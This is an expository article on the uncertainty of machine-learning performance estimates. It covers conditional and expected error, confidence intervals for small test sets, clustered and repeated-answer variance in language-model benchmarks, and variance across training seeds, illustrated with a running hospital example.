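# Uncertainty in Machine-Learning Performance Estimates: From Model Fitting to Cross-Validation

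## What a performance estimate measures and the four stages behind it

Supervised machine learning builds a prediction rule from examples with known answers. For instance, a hospital that wants to predict heart disease collects the records of past patients, each with some measurements (age, cholesterol, the result of a stress test) and an outcome (disease or no disease). It then runs a program that fits a relationship between the measurements and the outcome. The rule is useful only if it also works for patients outside that collection. A performance estimate is a number, usually an accuracy or an error rate, that approximates how well the rule will work for those patients.

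In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) treat a benchmark score as one realization of a random variable. The same study would have produced a different score with other patients in the data or another random seed in the program.

### Data, loss and fitted models

The theory starts from a distribution $P$ that produces pairs $(X, Y)$, where $X$ is a patient's measurements (the features) and $Y$ is the outcome. $P$ is unknown, and a data set is a finite sample from it. Most of the mathematics of error estimation assumes that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same $P$ and that no record carries information about another. Time series violate this assumption, as do multiple records from the same patient, which *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan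 and Tuncer, 2026) discusses at length.

A loss function $L(y, \hat y)$ assigns a penalty to a single prediction $\hat y$ when the true outcome is $y$. Under the 0-1 loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical outcomes, the usual loss is the squared difference between $y$ and $\hat y$.

A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ turns a training set $D$ into a fitted model $\hat f_D = \mathcal{A}(D)$. Fitting sets the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression or the split points of a decision tree. Hyperparameters are choices that must be made before fitting starts, such as how deep the tree may grow, how heavily to penalize large coefficients, and how to fill in missing values. A configuration is one complete setting of the hyperparameters.

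The average loss on the training set is a poor guide to future performance. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a decision tree keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single patient. The tree predicts its training data perfectly but may fail on other patients. Analysts therefore divide their records into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for comparing configurations, and a test set for a final measurement of the chosen model. A record's role depends on how the analyst uses it. As Baygin and colleagues point out, records used to decide when to stop training a neural network are development data, whatever they are called. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009), however, uses "validation set" for the held-out part of a two-way split, which most machine-learning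 researchers would call the test set.

Suppose a team has 1,000 patient records. It fits 100 configurations, each on the same 600 records, and scores the 100 fitted models on another 200. It keeps the model with the lowest validation error and runs that model once on the last 200 records. The model misclassifies about 40 of them, so the team reports an error near 20%. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives this split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 as an example of typical practice.

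### Conditional error and expected error

The 20% could be an estimate of either of two quantities. The conditional error is the average loss of one particular fitted model on new data from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{Err}(D) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(Y, \hat f_D(X)) \mid D\,\big].$$

The average here runs over new patients $(X, Y)$ only, while the training set $D$ stays fixed. In the example it is the error rate the team would find if it could run its one chosen model on an endless supply of new patients. The expected error averages the conditional error over all training sets of a given size $n$:

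$$\mathrm{Err}_n = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,\mathrm{Err}(D)\,\big], \qquad |D| = n.$$

$\mathrm{Err}_n$ is a property of the learning algorithm at training size $n$ for a given data distribution, not of any particular model. If the algorithm uses random numbers, $\mathrm{Err}_n$ also averages over them.

Whether conditional or expected error matters depends on who needs the estimate. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, contrasts two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the instrument, so it needs to know that classifier's accuracy. A company whose e-mail program trains a new junk-mail filter for each user ships a learning algorithm, so it needs to know how good the resulting filters will usually be. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in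 *Cross-validation*, make the same distinction between a practitioner who deploys a specific model and needs its conditional error, and a researcher who compares fitting algorithms and needs their expected error.

Researchers often don't state which of the two errors they are estimating. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, found it not uncommon for researchers to propose interval methods without formally specifying the target. For many simple learners this does little harm, because the two errors are so close that an interval for one also works for the other, but for random forests with many features the gap can be substantial. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators follow the practice in clinical trials and specify the estimand,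 the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a method. That seems right, especially because cross-validation may estimate a different quantity from the one its user has in mind.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) defines the learning algorithm as everything that happens before the test, including the search over configurations. Under this definition, the training set in the running example has 800 records, and the expected error is that of the whole procedure of fitting 100 configurations on 600 records and keeping the one that performs best on the other 200.

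### The same study, run again

If the team repeated its study with 1,000 new patients from the same distribution, each of four stages would produce a different result.

The first stage is fitting. A different sample of 600 training records would give different coefficients or tree splits, and so a model with a different conditional error. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) fitted a regression model for death within 30 days of a heart attack to 40,830 patients, then refitted it to 500 random resamples of the same data. For a patient with an estimated risk of 20%, the refitted models gave risks between about 15% and 25%. When they started from a random subset of 500 patients instead, the risks for such a patient ranged from about 0 to 80%. The c-statistic varied much less, mostly staying between 0.77 and 0.82 in the smaller data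 set. It is the share of patient pairs (one who died, one who survived) in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died. Riley and colleagues computed it on the same 500 patients who had supplied the resamples, so it doesn't measure performance on new patients, but it does show that a model's overall score can stay stable across refits while its predictions for individual patients vary widely.

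Even training twice on the same 600 patient records can produce two different models, because many algorithms start from random initial weights or process the examples in random order.

Then comes selection. On 200 other validation records the 100 configurations would line up in a different order, and another one might win. If the team picks its candidates at random, the candidates themselves would differ. Bouthillier and colleagues write this as a composition: a search procedure $\mathrm{HOpt}$ takes the development data $S$ and produces a configuration, a fitting procedure $\mathrm{Opt}$ takes the data and that configuration and produces a model, and the final model is

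$$\hat h = \mathrm{Opt}\big(S, \mathrm{HOpt}(S)\big).$$

Both procedures are partly random, and variation in the search carries over into the model. Selection also biases the winner's score. The lowest of 100 noisy validation errors is probably low partly by luck, so it makes the chosen configuration look better than it is. This bias is usually called optimism, and it is the reason for keeping a separate test set.

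Pipeline construction covers everything between the raw data and the predictions. Baygin and colleagues include imputation of missing values, normalization, feature selection, class rebalancing, calibration of probabilities and the choice of a decision threshold, along with the fitting itself. The average cholesterol value used to fill a gap in a record would vary between repetitions, as would a list of the 20 most predictive features, but a fixed conversion of units would stay the same. A second team with the same records might vary the result further by dropping incomplete records that the first team filled in. Some mistakes at this stage cause no variation. For example, if the team chooses its features on all 1,000 records before splitting them, information from the test records reaches the model (leakage), and the repetitions will all tend to overestimate performance.

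The last stage is performance estimation. Even with the same model, another 200 test patients might produce 36 mistakes, or 45. Wrong labels add to this uncertainty. Dietterich notes that when a fixed fraction of the test labels is wrong at random, no algorithm can achieve an error rate below that fraction. If 5% of the diagnoses were wrong, a perfect model would appear to err on about 5% of patients.

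The team could also keep its 1,000 patients and shuffle them into new groups of 600, 200 and 200. The estimate would change again. Variation that comes only from how the data happened to be divided is called split noise, and it can be large in small data sets. Wright and colleagues ran a boosted-tree algorithm with default settings on 270 heart patients and got an accuracy of 78.9% with ten-fold cross-validation and 67.8% with a single split into training and test data. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on more patients, which probably explains some of the difference, but an 11-point gap is still a reason not to rely on one small test set.

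### Bias, variance, standard error and coverage

Statisticians judge an estimator, a rule for turning data into an estimate, by its behaviour over many imagined repetitions. If $\hat R$ is the estimate and $\theta$ is its target, the bias is the average estimate minus the target, $\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - \theta$. For an error rate, a negative bias means the estimate is optimistic and a positive bias means it is pessimistic. Pessimism typically arises when the team tests a model fitted to 600 records and then refits the same configuration to all 1,000 for use in the clinic, because the refitted model will usually be a little better than the tested one.

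The variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - \mathbb{E}[\hat R])^2\big],$$

and its square root is the standard error, which has the advantage of being in the same units as the estimate. For one fixed model with a true error rate of 20% and a test set of 200, the standard error is a little under 3 percentage points. (In practice analysts have to estimate the standard error from the data, and they use the same name for the result.)

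Machine-learning texts also use "bias" and "variance" to describe the learner. Bias is then how far its predictions are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they change from one training set to the next. These are easy to confuse with the bias and variance of a performance estimate. A tiny test set can give an erratic score even when the algorithm is very stable, and a huge test set can measure a model's error almost exactly even if retraining on different data would produce a very different model.

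A confidence interval is a range computed from the data that is meant to contain the target with a stated frequency. The common 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which in the example gives roughly 14.5% to 25.5%. Coverage is how often such intervals actually contain their target over repeated data sets. A nominal 95% interval can have 80% coverage if the standard error is too small or the estimate is biased, and the analyst cannot tell this from a single interval. When the target is the conditional error, it changes with each repetition because each repetition produces a new model. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues define coverage broadly enough to allow for this.

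### Evaluation noise and training variability

The four stages feed into a single score, but probability theory offers a clean way to divide up that score's variance. Let $\hat f$ be the model that comes out of the first three stages and $\hat R$ its average loss on a separate test set. The law of total variance, which Eve and colleagues apply to this setting, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R \mid \hat f)\big]}_{\text{evaluation noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R \mid \hat f]\big)}_{\text{training variability}}.$$

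The first term, evaluation noise, arises because test sets are finite. A fixed model's score scatters around its conditional error from one test set to another, and the term is the size of that scatter, averaged over the models that the procedure might have produced. Training variability is the variation in conditional error between those models, which can come from different training data, seeds or winning configurations. It would remain even if the test set were so large that each model's score equaled its conditional error.

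The evaluation noise in the running example has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. Suppose that the conditional errors of the models from repeated studies had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Because variances add, the score would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 3.2$ points. Using four times as many test records would halve the evaluation noise to 1.4 points but leave the training variability at 1.5 points.

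The hospital that deploys this one model needs to consider only the evaluation noise, since its model is already fixed. Someone who wants to know how good the algorithm is needs to consider training variability as well. The spread of the 200 individual losses from a single run gives a fair idea of the evaluation noise, but Dietterich says that measuring training variability requires running the learning algorithm several times. Which term is larger often depends on the algorithm. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that evaluation noise usually dominates for stable methods such as linear regression. Neither term includes bias, so an estimate from a pipeline with data leakage can have a small variance and still be badly wrong.

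### Ways of dividing the data

Every record in the test set is one fewer for training, and with only 1,000 patients that loss makes the model worse. Researchers have therefore devised several ways to divide the data, most of which use the same record for training in one fit and for testing in another.

- Hold-out splits the data once, fits the model on one part and averages its loss over the other. The team's design is a hold-out with an extra part for selection.

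- K-fold cross-validation divides the $n$ records into $K$ equal parts, or folds, and predicts each fold with a model fitted to the other $K-1$. The estimate is the average of all $n$ losses, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, \hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i)\big)$, where $\hat f^{(-k(i))}$ is the model fitted without the fold that contains record $i$.

- Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case $K = n$, in which each model trains on all records but one and predicts that one. The training sets are almost full size, at the price of 1,000 fits for 1,000 patients.

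- Repeated random splitting, also called subsampling or Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws a fresh hold-out split many times and averages the results. Test sets from different splits may overlap, so the analyst can choose the number of splits and the size of the test set separately.

- The bootstrap draws $n$ records from the data with replacement, fits a model to them, tests it on the records that the draw missed, and repeats this many times. A given record escapes all $n$ draws with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n \approx e^{-1}$, so on average about 63.2% of the records end up in the training sample.

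All of these schemes except the single hold-out average over models that share much of their training data. The losses are therefore not independent, which makes the variance of a cross-validation estimate hard to estimate.

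## Uncertainty from a finite test set

Evaluation noise is easiest to study when the model is fixed. The hospital team has one fitted model, so the only randomness is in which 200 patients ended up in the test set. How much might the error rate on those patients differ from the model's conditional error?

### The binomial standard error

Let $p$ be the conditional error under the 0-1 loss. For a patient drawn at random, the loss $\ell_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $\ell_i^2 = \ell_i$, its variance is $\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2] - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of errors among $n$ patients has variance $np(1-p)$. The error rate $\hat p$ is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$:

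$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, hence the name binomial standard error. Since the team doesn't know $p$, it uses $\hat p$ instead. With 40 errors among 200 patients, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 200} \approx 0.028$, the 2.8 percentage points quoted earlier, and the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 5.5 points. The formula holds even if some patients are harder to classify than others, as long as the team draws patients independently.

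Bouthillier and colleagues checked the binomial model on three classification tasks. They retrained neural networks on bootstrap samples of the data and compared the spread of the scores with the binomial prediction. The two roughly matched, which suggests the limited size of the test sets explained most of the spread. They add that correlated errors would widen the distribution.

If examples can earn partial credit, the general formula replaces $p(1-p)$ with the sample variance of the individual losses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models used the binomial formula even for partial-credit scores. This tends to make the intervals too wide, because a score that is always 0 or 1 has the largest variance possible for its mean.

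### Detecting a one-point change

The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so detecting small differences requires very large test sets. For a 95% interval of plus or minus one point around an error of 20%, the team would need $1.96^2 \times 0.16 / 0.01^2 \approx 6{,}150$ patients. Even then, the team would miss a one-point improvement over a known error rate of 20% about half the time, because the true difference would be about 1.96 standard errors, which is the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

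To detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, the standard error has to be small enough that $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}$, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a one-point change from a known rate would take about 12,500 patients. Detecting a one-point difference between two models on separate test sets would take about 25,000 patients for each model, although testing both on the same patients usually lowers the number. With its 200 patients, the team can reliably detect only a change from a known rate of about eight points or more.

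Miller works out a similar example for two language models that answer the same questions. Under plausible assumptions about their scores, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many.

### How small common test sets are

Many data sets are far below these sizes. Eve and colleagues looked at the most used fifth of the data sets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 records in total. If researchers hold out a fifth of such a data set, they have at most 200 test examples, like the hospital.

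Researchers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks. Some older benchmarks have thousands of questions, but harder ones written by experts are often much smaller, as *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) documents. Benchmarks for agents (systems that use software tools to complete tasks in several steps) are also small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists nine from one leaderboard, with between 33 and 307 tasks each. The table applies the binomial formula to a system that solves half the tasks.

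| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | 95% interval, plus or minus | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 15 | 25 points | Bowyer and colleagues |
| AssistantBench (leaderboard subset) | web assistance | 33 | 17 points | Hardy and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning competitions | 75 | 11 points | Bowyer and colleagues |
| HumanEval | short programs | 164 | 7.7 points | Miller |
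| USACO | competitive programming | 307 | 5.6 points | Hardy and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 500 | 4.4 points | Bowyer and colleagues |

Subgroups of a test set are even smaller. FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues note that some categories contain fewer than three. The clinic's team also relies on a subgroup when it reports sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the model detects. If 60 of the 200 test patients have heart disease, then $n$ is 60, and a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points.

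Most benchmark papers don't report this uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The methods are decades old, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, attributes part of this underreporting to the lack of a standard tool that works directly with question-level results.

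### Small samples and scores near 0 or 1

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent losses approximately normal. The approximation is poor when there are few examples or few errors. If a model makes no errors on 20 patients, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 0%. If it makes one error, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower end falls below zero for any test set of 14 or more patients if the model makes one, two or three errors, so more data doesn't entirely solve the problem.

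Bowyer and colleagues measured the coverage of several intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. At 100 examples, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller samples. Intervals from bootstrapping the test examples also had coverage below the nominal level.

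Wilson's score interval, from 1927, is a simple replacement. The normal interval computes its standard error at $\hat p$, which may be far from $p$. Wilson's keeps every candidate value of $p$ that is compatible with the data when the standard error is computed at that candidate:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Solving this quadratic inequality gives the two ends:

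$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2}.$$

The Wilson interval's centre lies between $\hat p$ and 50%, and its width stays positive even when there are no errors. With no errors in 20 test cases, the interval runs from 0% to 16.1%, and with one error it runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. For the hospital's 40 errors in 200 cases, it runs from 15.0% to 26.1%, which is close to the normal interval.

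The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains every $p$ that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. Its coverage never drops below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian alternative starts by treating all values of $p$ as equally likely. After $s$ errors in $n$ examples, the interval is the central 95% of the $\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\, 1+n-s)$ distribution for $p$. With no errors in 20 examples, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0% to 16.8% and the Bayesian interval is 0.1% to 16.1%.

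Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval somewhat, because it draws the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. But in further runs with other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal interval. Wilson's method needs no prior. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the normal interval works for thousands of examples. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute with standard software, so it seems the better default for an error rate on a few hundred examples.

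Some metrics, such as the F1 score, are not averages over examples. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct. For such metrics, Bowyer and colleagues put a Bayesian distribution on the probabilities of the four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and compute the score from random draws from that distribution. The resulting intervals had close to nominal coverage in their simulations, while the bootstrap's coverage was again too low.

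### Clustered examples

All of these intervals assume independent examples. Reading-comprehension benchmarks violate this assumption because they include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Each additional question about a passage therefore adds less information than a question about a new passage.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this kind of data. Let $\ell_{i,c}$ be the loss on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and let $\mathrm{SE}$ be the ordinary standard error. Then

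$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(\ell_{i,c} - \hat p)(\ell_{j,c} - \hat p)}.$$

The triple sum runs over all pairs of questions within the same cluster. A pair adds to the total if both losses are above average or both are below it. If losses within clusters are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero and the result is close to that of the ordinary formula. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single observation.

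With equal clusters of $m$ examples and a correlation $\rho$ between losses in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the hospital's 200 test records came from only 50 patients with four visits each, and the correlation was 0.5. The factor would be 2.5, so the records would be equivalent to 80 independent ones. The standard error would rise from 2.8 to 4.5 points.

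The correction can be large. Miller computed both standard errors for models from the AI company Anthropic. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. Tripling the standard error divides the effective sample size by nine, which leaves roughly 1,000 questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so the increase doesn't depend only on the number of questions per passage.

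The clustered formula needs a fair number of clusters. In simulations with little data, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage. A Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, varying around an overall rate, did better than every alternative they tried.

### Repeated answers from a language model

The hospital's decision tree always gives the same prediction for the same record, but a language model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This is because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution.

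Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of its average score $\bar s$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{K}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ measures variation between questions, some of which are easier for the model than others. $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$ measures variation between repeated answers to the same question. Sampling $K$ answers per question and averaging their scores divides only this second term by $K$. When $K = 1$, the two terms add up to the binomial variance, so the ordinary standard error from a single run already includes both.

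In Miller's example, $q$ is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between answers is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points with one answer each, 2.5 with four, and 2.0 with infinitely many. Asking 800 different questions once takes as many answers as asking 200 questions four times but gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so new questions are the better choice where they are available.

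A common mistake with repeated answers is to treat 800 answers to 200 questions as 800 independent observations. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.8 points, when the correct figure is 2.5. The analyst should average the answers to each question and compute the standard error from the 200 averages.

The other is to run the whole test several times and report the spread of the total scores as the error bar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for this. The spread reflects only how much the model's answers to the same questions vary between runs. A model that always gave the same answers would have no spread, yet its score would still change with a new set of questions.

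Wang also shows how to estimate the two parts from question-level data. If $\bar a_i$ is the share of correct answers among the $K$ answers to question $i$, the variance of these shares across questions overstates $\mathrm{Var}(q)$, because each share is itself noisy. The corrected estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(q) = \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar a_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar a_i(1-\bar a_i).$$

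The correction is needed however many questions there are, because every question contributes the same kind of bias. In a test on differences between models, with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled questions.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, to reduce noise. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and $q$ is again uniform between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero the model always picks its more likely answer, so each $q$ becomes 0 or 1. The variation between answers disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and resampling can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Wang found a similar shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about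 code. Variation between answers dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions at 0.2, with about the same total. For tests where the model answers in a single token, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct token directly, which removes the variation between answers without changing the model's behaviour.

Repeated answers can show more than the average score, such as how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to the success rates of individual tasks, and its estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

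Whether the interval should include variation between questions depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, presents a statistical model that makes this choice explicit. NIST's overview of the work, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, only variation between answers to the same question counts, so the ordinary interval is too wide. In the example with 200 questions and four answers each, the standard error would be 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.5 points for generalized accuracy.

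Most people who read a benchmark score care about accuracy on the wider universe of questions. The interval for this generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample from that universe, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling to choose their items. If a benchmark's creators picked questions because they were easy to obtain, the score may be a biased estimate of generalized accuracy, and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

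### One fixed model

The intervals in this section each apply to one fixed model. They reflect evaluation noise but not training variability, and they assume that the team did not use the test patients to choose the model.

A larger test set does not correct these omissions. Hardy and colleagues, for example, measured how reliably leaderboards rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models, whose ranking should also hold under other scaffolds, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most 0.097, because the leaderboards had tested each model with so few scaffolds.

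## Variance from fitting the model

Intervals for one fixed model leave out training variability. Most of the evidence on how much fitting contributes to that variability comes from neural networks, which researchers have retrained hundreds or thousands of times.

### Why two fits differ

Two fits of one configuration can differ for several reasons:

- The training sample, as when the hospital team repeats its study with new patients.

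- Initial weights. A neural network starts with random numbers as its parameters (weights) and improves them in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a few training examples. Different starting points lead to different final weights.

- Data order. The program usually shuffles the examples before each pass through the training set (an epoch), which changes the sequence of steps.

- Augmentation. Image classifiers often train on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image.

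- Dropout. At each step the program switches off a random part of the network, to keep it from fitting the training data too closely.

- Numerical nondeterminism. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different sum. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order may change from run to run.

Random forests and boosted trees have fewer random elements, mainly the choice of rows and columns for each tree. In ordinary linear regression, the only random element is the training sample.

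A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Reusing the same seed repeats the initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout, but rounding can still differ. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different GPU models and software versions, and they could not make their image-segmentation program perfectly reproducible.

Removing a source of randomness can make results less stable. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* compared a standard neural network with a restricted version that had no dropout or shuffling. On housing data, the squared error across 50 seeds had a range of 0.0185 for the standard network and 0.0484 for the restricted one. Dropout and shuffling seem to help the network reach similarly good solutions from different starting points.

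### Five tasks and 200 seeds per source

The 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues is the historical reference for how much variance each source contributes. They used five tasks: classifying small images (CIFAR-10), segmenting photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune-system molecules. The models ranged from a network with one hidden layer to BERT, an early pretrained language model.

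For each task, they fixed a reasonable configuration. They then varied one source of variation at a time, training with 200 different seeds for that source and keeping all others at their initial values. To vary the data, they drew bootstrap samples for training and tested each model on the records left out of its sample. They also studied three ways to search for a configuration: random search, Bayesian optimization (which uses earlier results to decide what to try next), and grid search with slightly shifted grids. They ran each method 20 times, with up to 200 configurations per run and the seeds for fitting held fixed.

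Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initialization generally caused less than half as much. Data order and, on average, the search methods each caused about as much as initialization. Together these fluctuations were of the same order as typical published improvements on the benchmarks. Deep-learning researchers at the time mostly varied only the initial weights, if they repeated training at all, so they missed the largest source of variance.

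However, each bootstrap sample changed both the training set and the records left over for testing. As the previous section mentioned, the binomial formula for a finite test set roughly predicted the resulting spread. Most of the variance attributed to data resampling was therefore probably evaluation noise, and the study doesn't show that the choice of training examples affects a model's conditional error more than the initial weights do.

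*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* shows the same pattern for tabular data. The squared error of a random forest on the housing data varied over a range of 0.0058 across 50 training seeds and 0.0525 across 50 random splits into training and test data. On bicycle-rental data, the same three splits out of ten gave the best scores for all the algorithms, and the same split gave the worst. One would expect this if some test sets were easier than others.

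### Lucky seeds on a finite test set

Evaluation noise also affects comparisons between seeds, even when all the models share a test set. Two networks with equal conditional error usually misclassify different images, so one may score higher on a given test set by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured this by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed.

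After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Some seeds produced models that exceeded 95%. To find out whether these models were better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half scored only 0.02 points above the average of all runs on the second half.

Jordan then compared the spread with a simple model in which a network's errors on different images are independent. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, the variance across seeds on a fixed test set of $n$ images is

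$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This has the same form as the variance from repeated answers by a language model. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences between the models, whose accuracy on the underlying distribution had an estimated standard deviation of only about 0.033 points. Choosing the best of many seeds would therefore mostly have selected a lucky score, an example of the optimism that comes from tuning.

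Networks with little training do differ in quality. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors would have given 0.22. Jordan also found real differences when fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) the larger version of BERT, which is known to be unstable, but only small ones for the smaller version. Real differences also appear when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. If a network is trained to convergence and tested on data similar to its training data, a retrained copy is likely to be about as good as the original, even if the two disagree on individual examples.

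### Why the contributions do not add up

It is tempting to measure the variance from each source separately and add the results to get the total. Bouthillier and colleagues warn against this because the contributions are not independent. Suppose that a score depends on two independent random choices, the initial weights $a$ and the data order $b$. Its variance has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = V_a + V_b + V_{ab}.$$

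$V_a$ is the variance of the average effects of the initial weights, and $V_b$ is the variance of the average effects of the data order. $V_{ab}$ is the interaction, which arises when the effect of a set of initial weights depends on the order of the data. An experiment that varies the weights and holds the order fixed measures $V_a + V_{ab}$ on average. The reverse experiment measures $V_b + V_{ab}$, so adding the two results counts the interaction twice.

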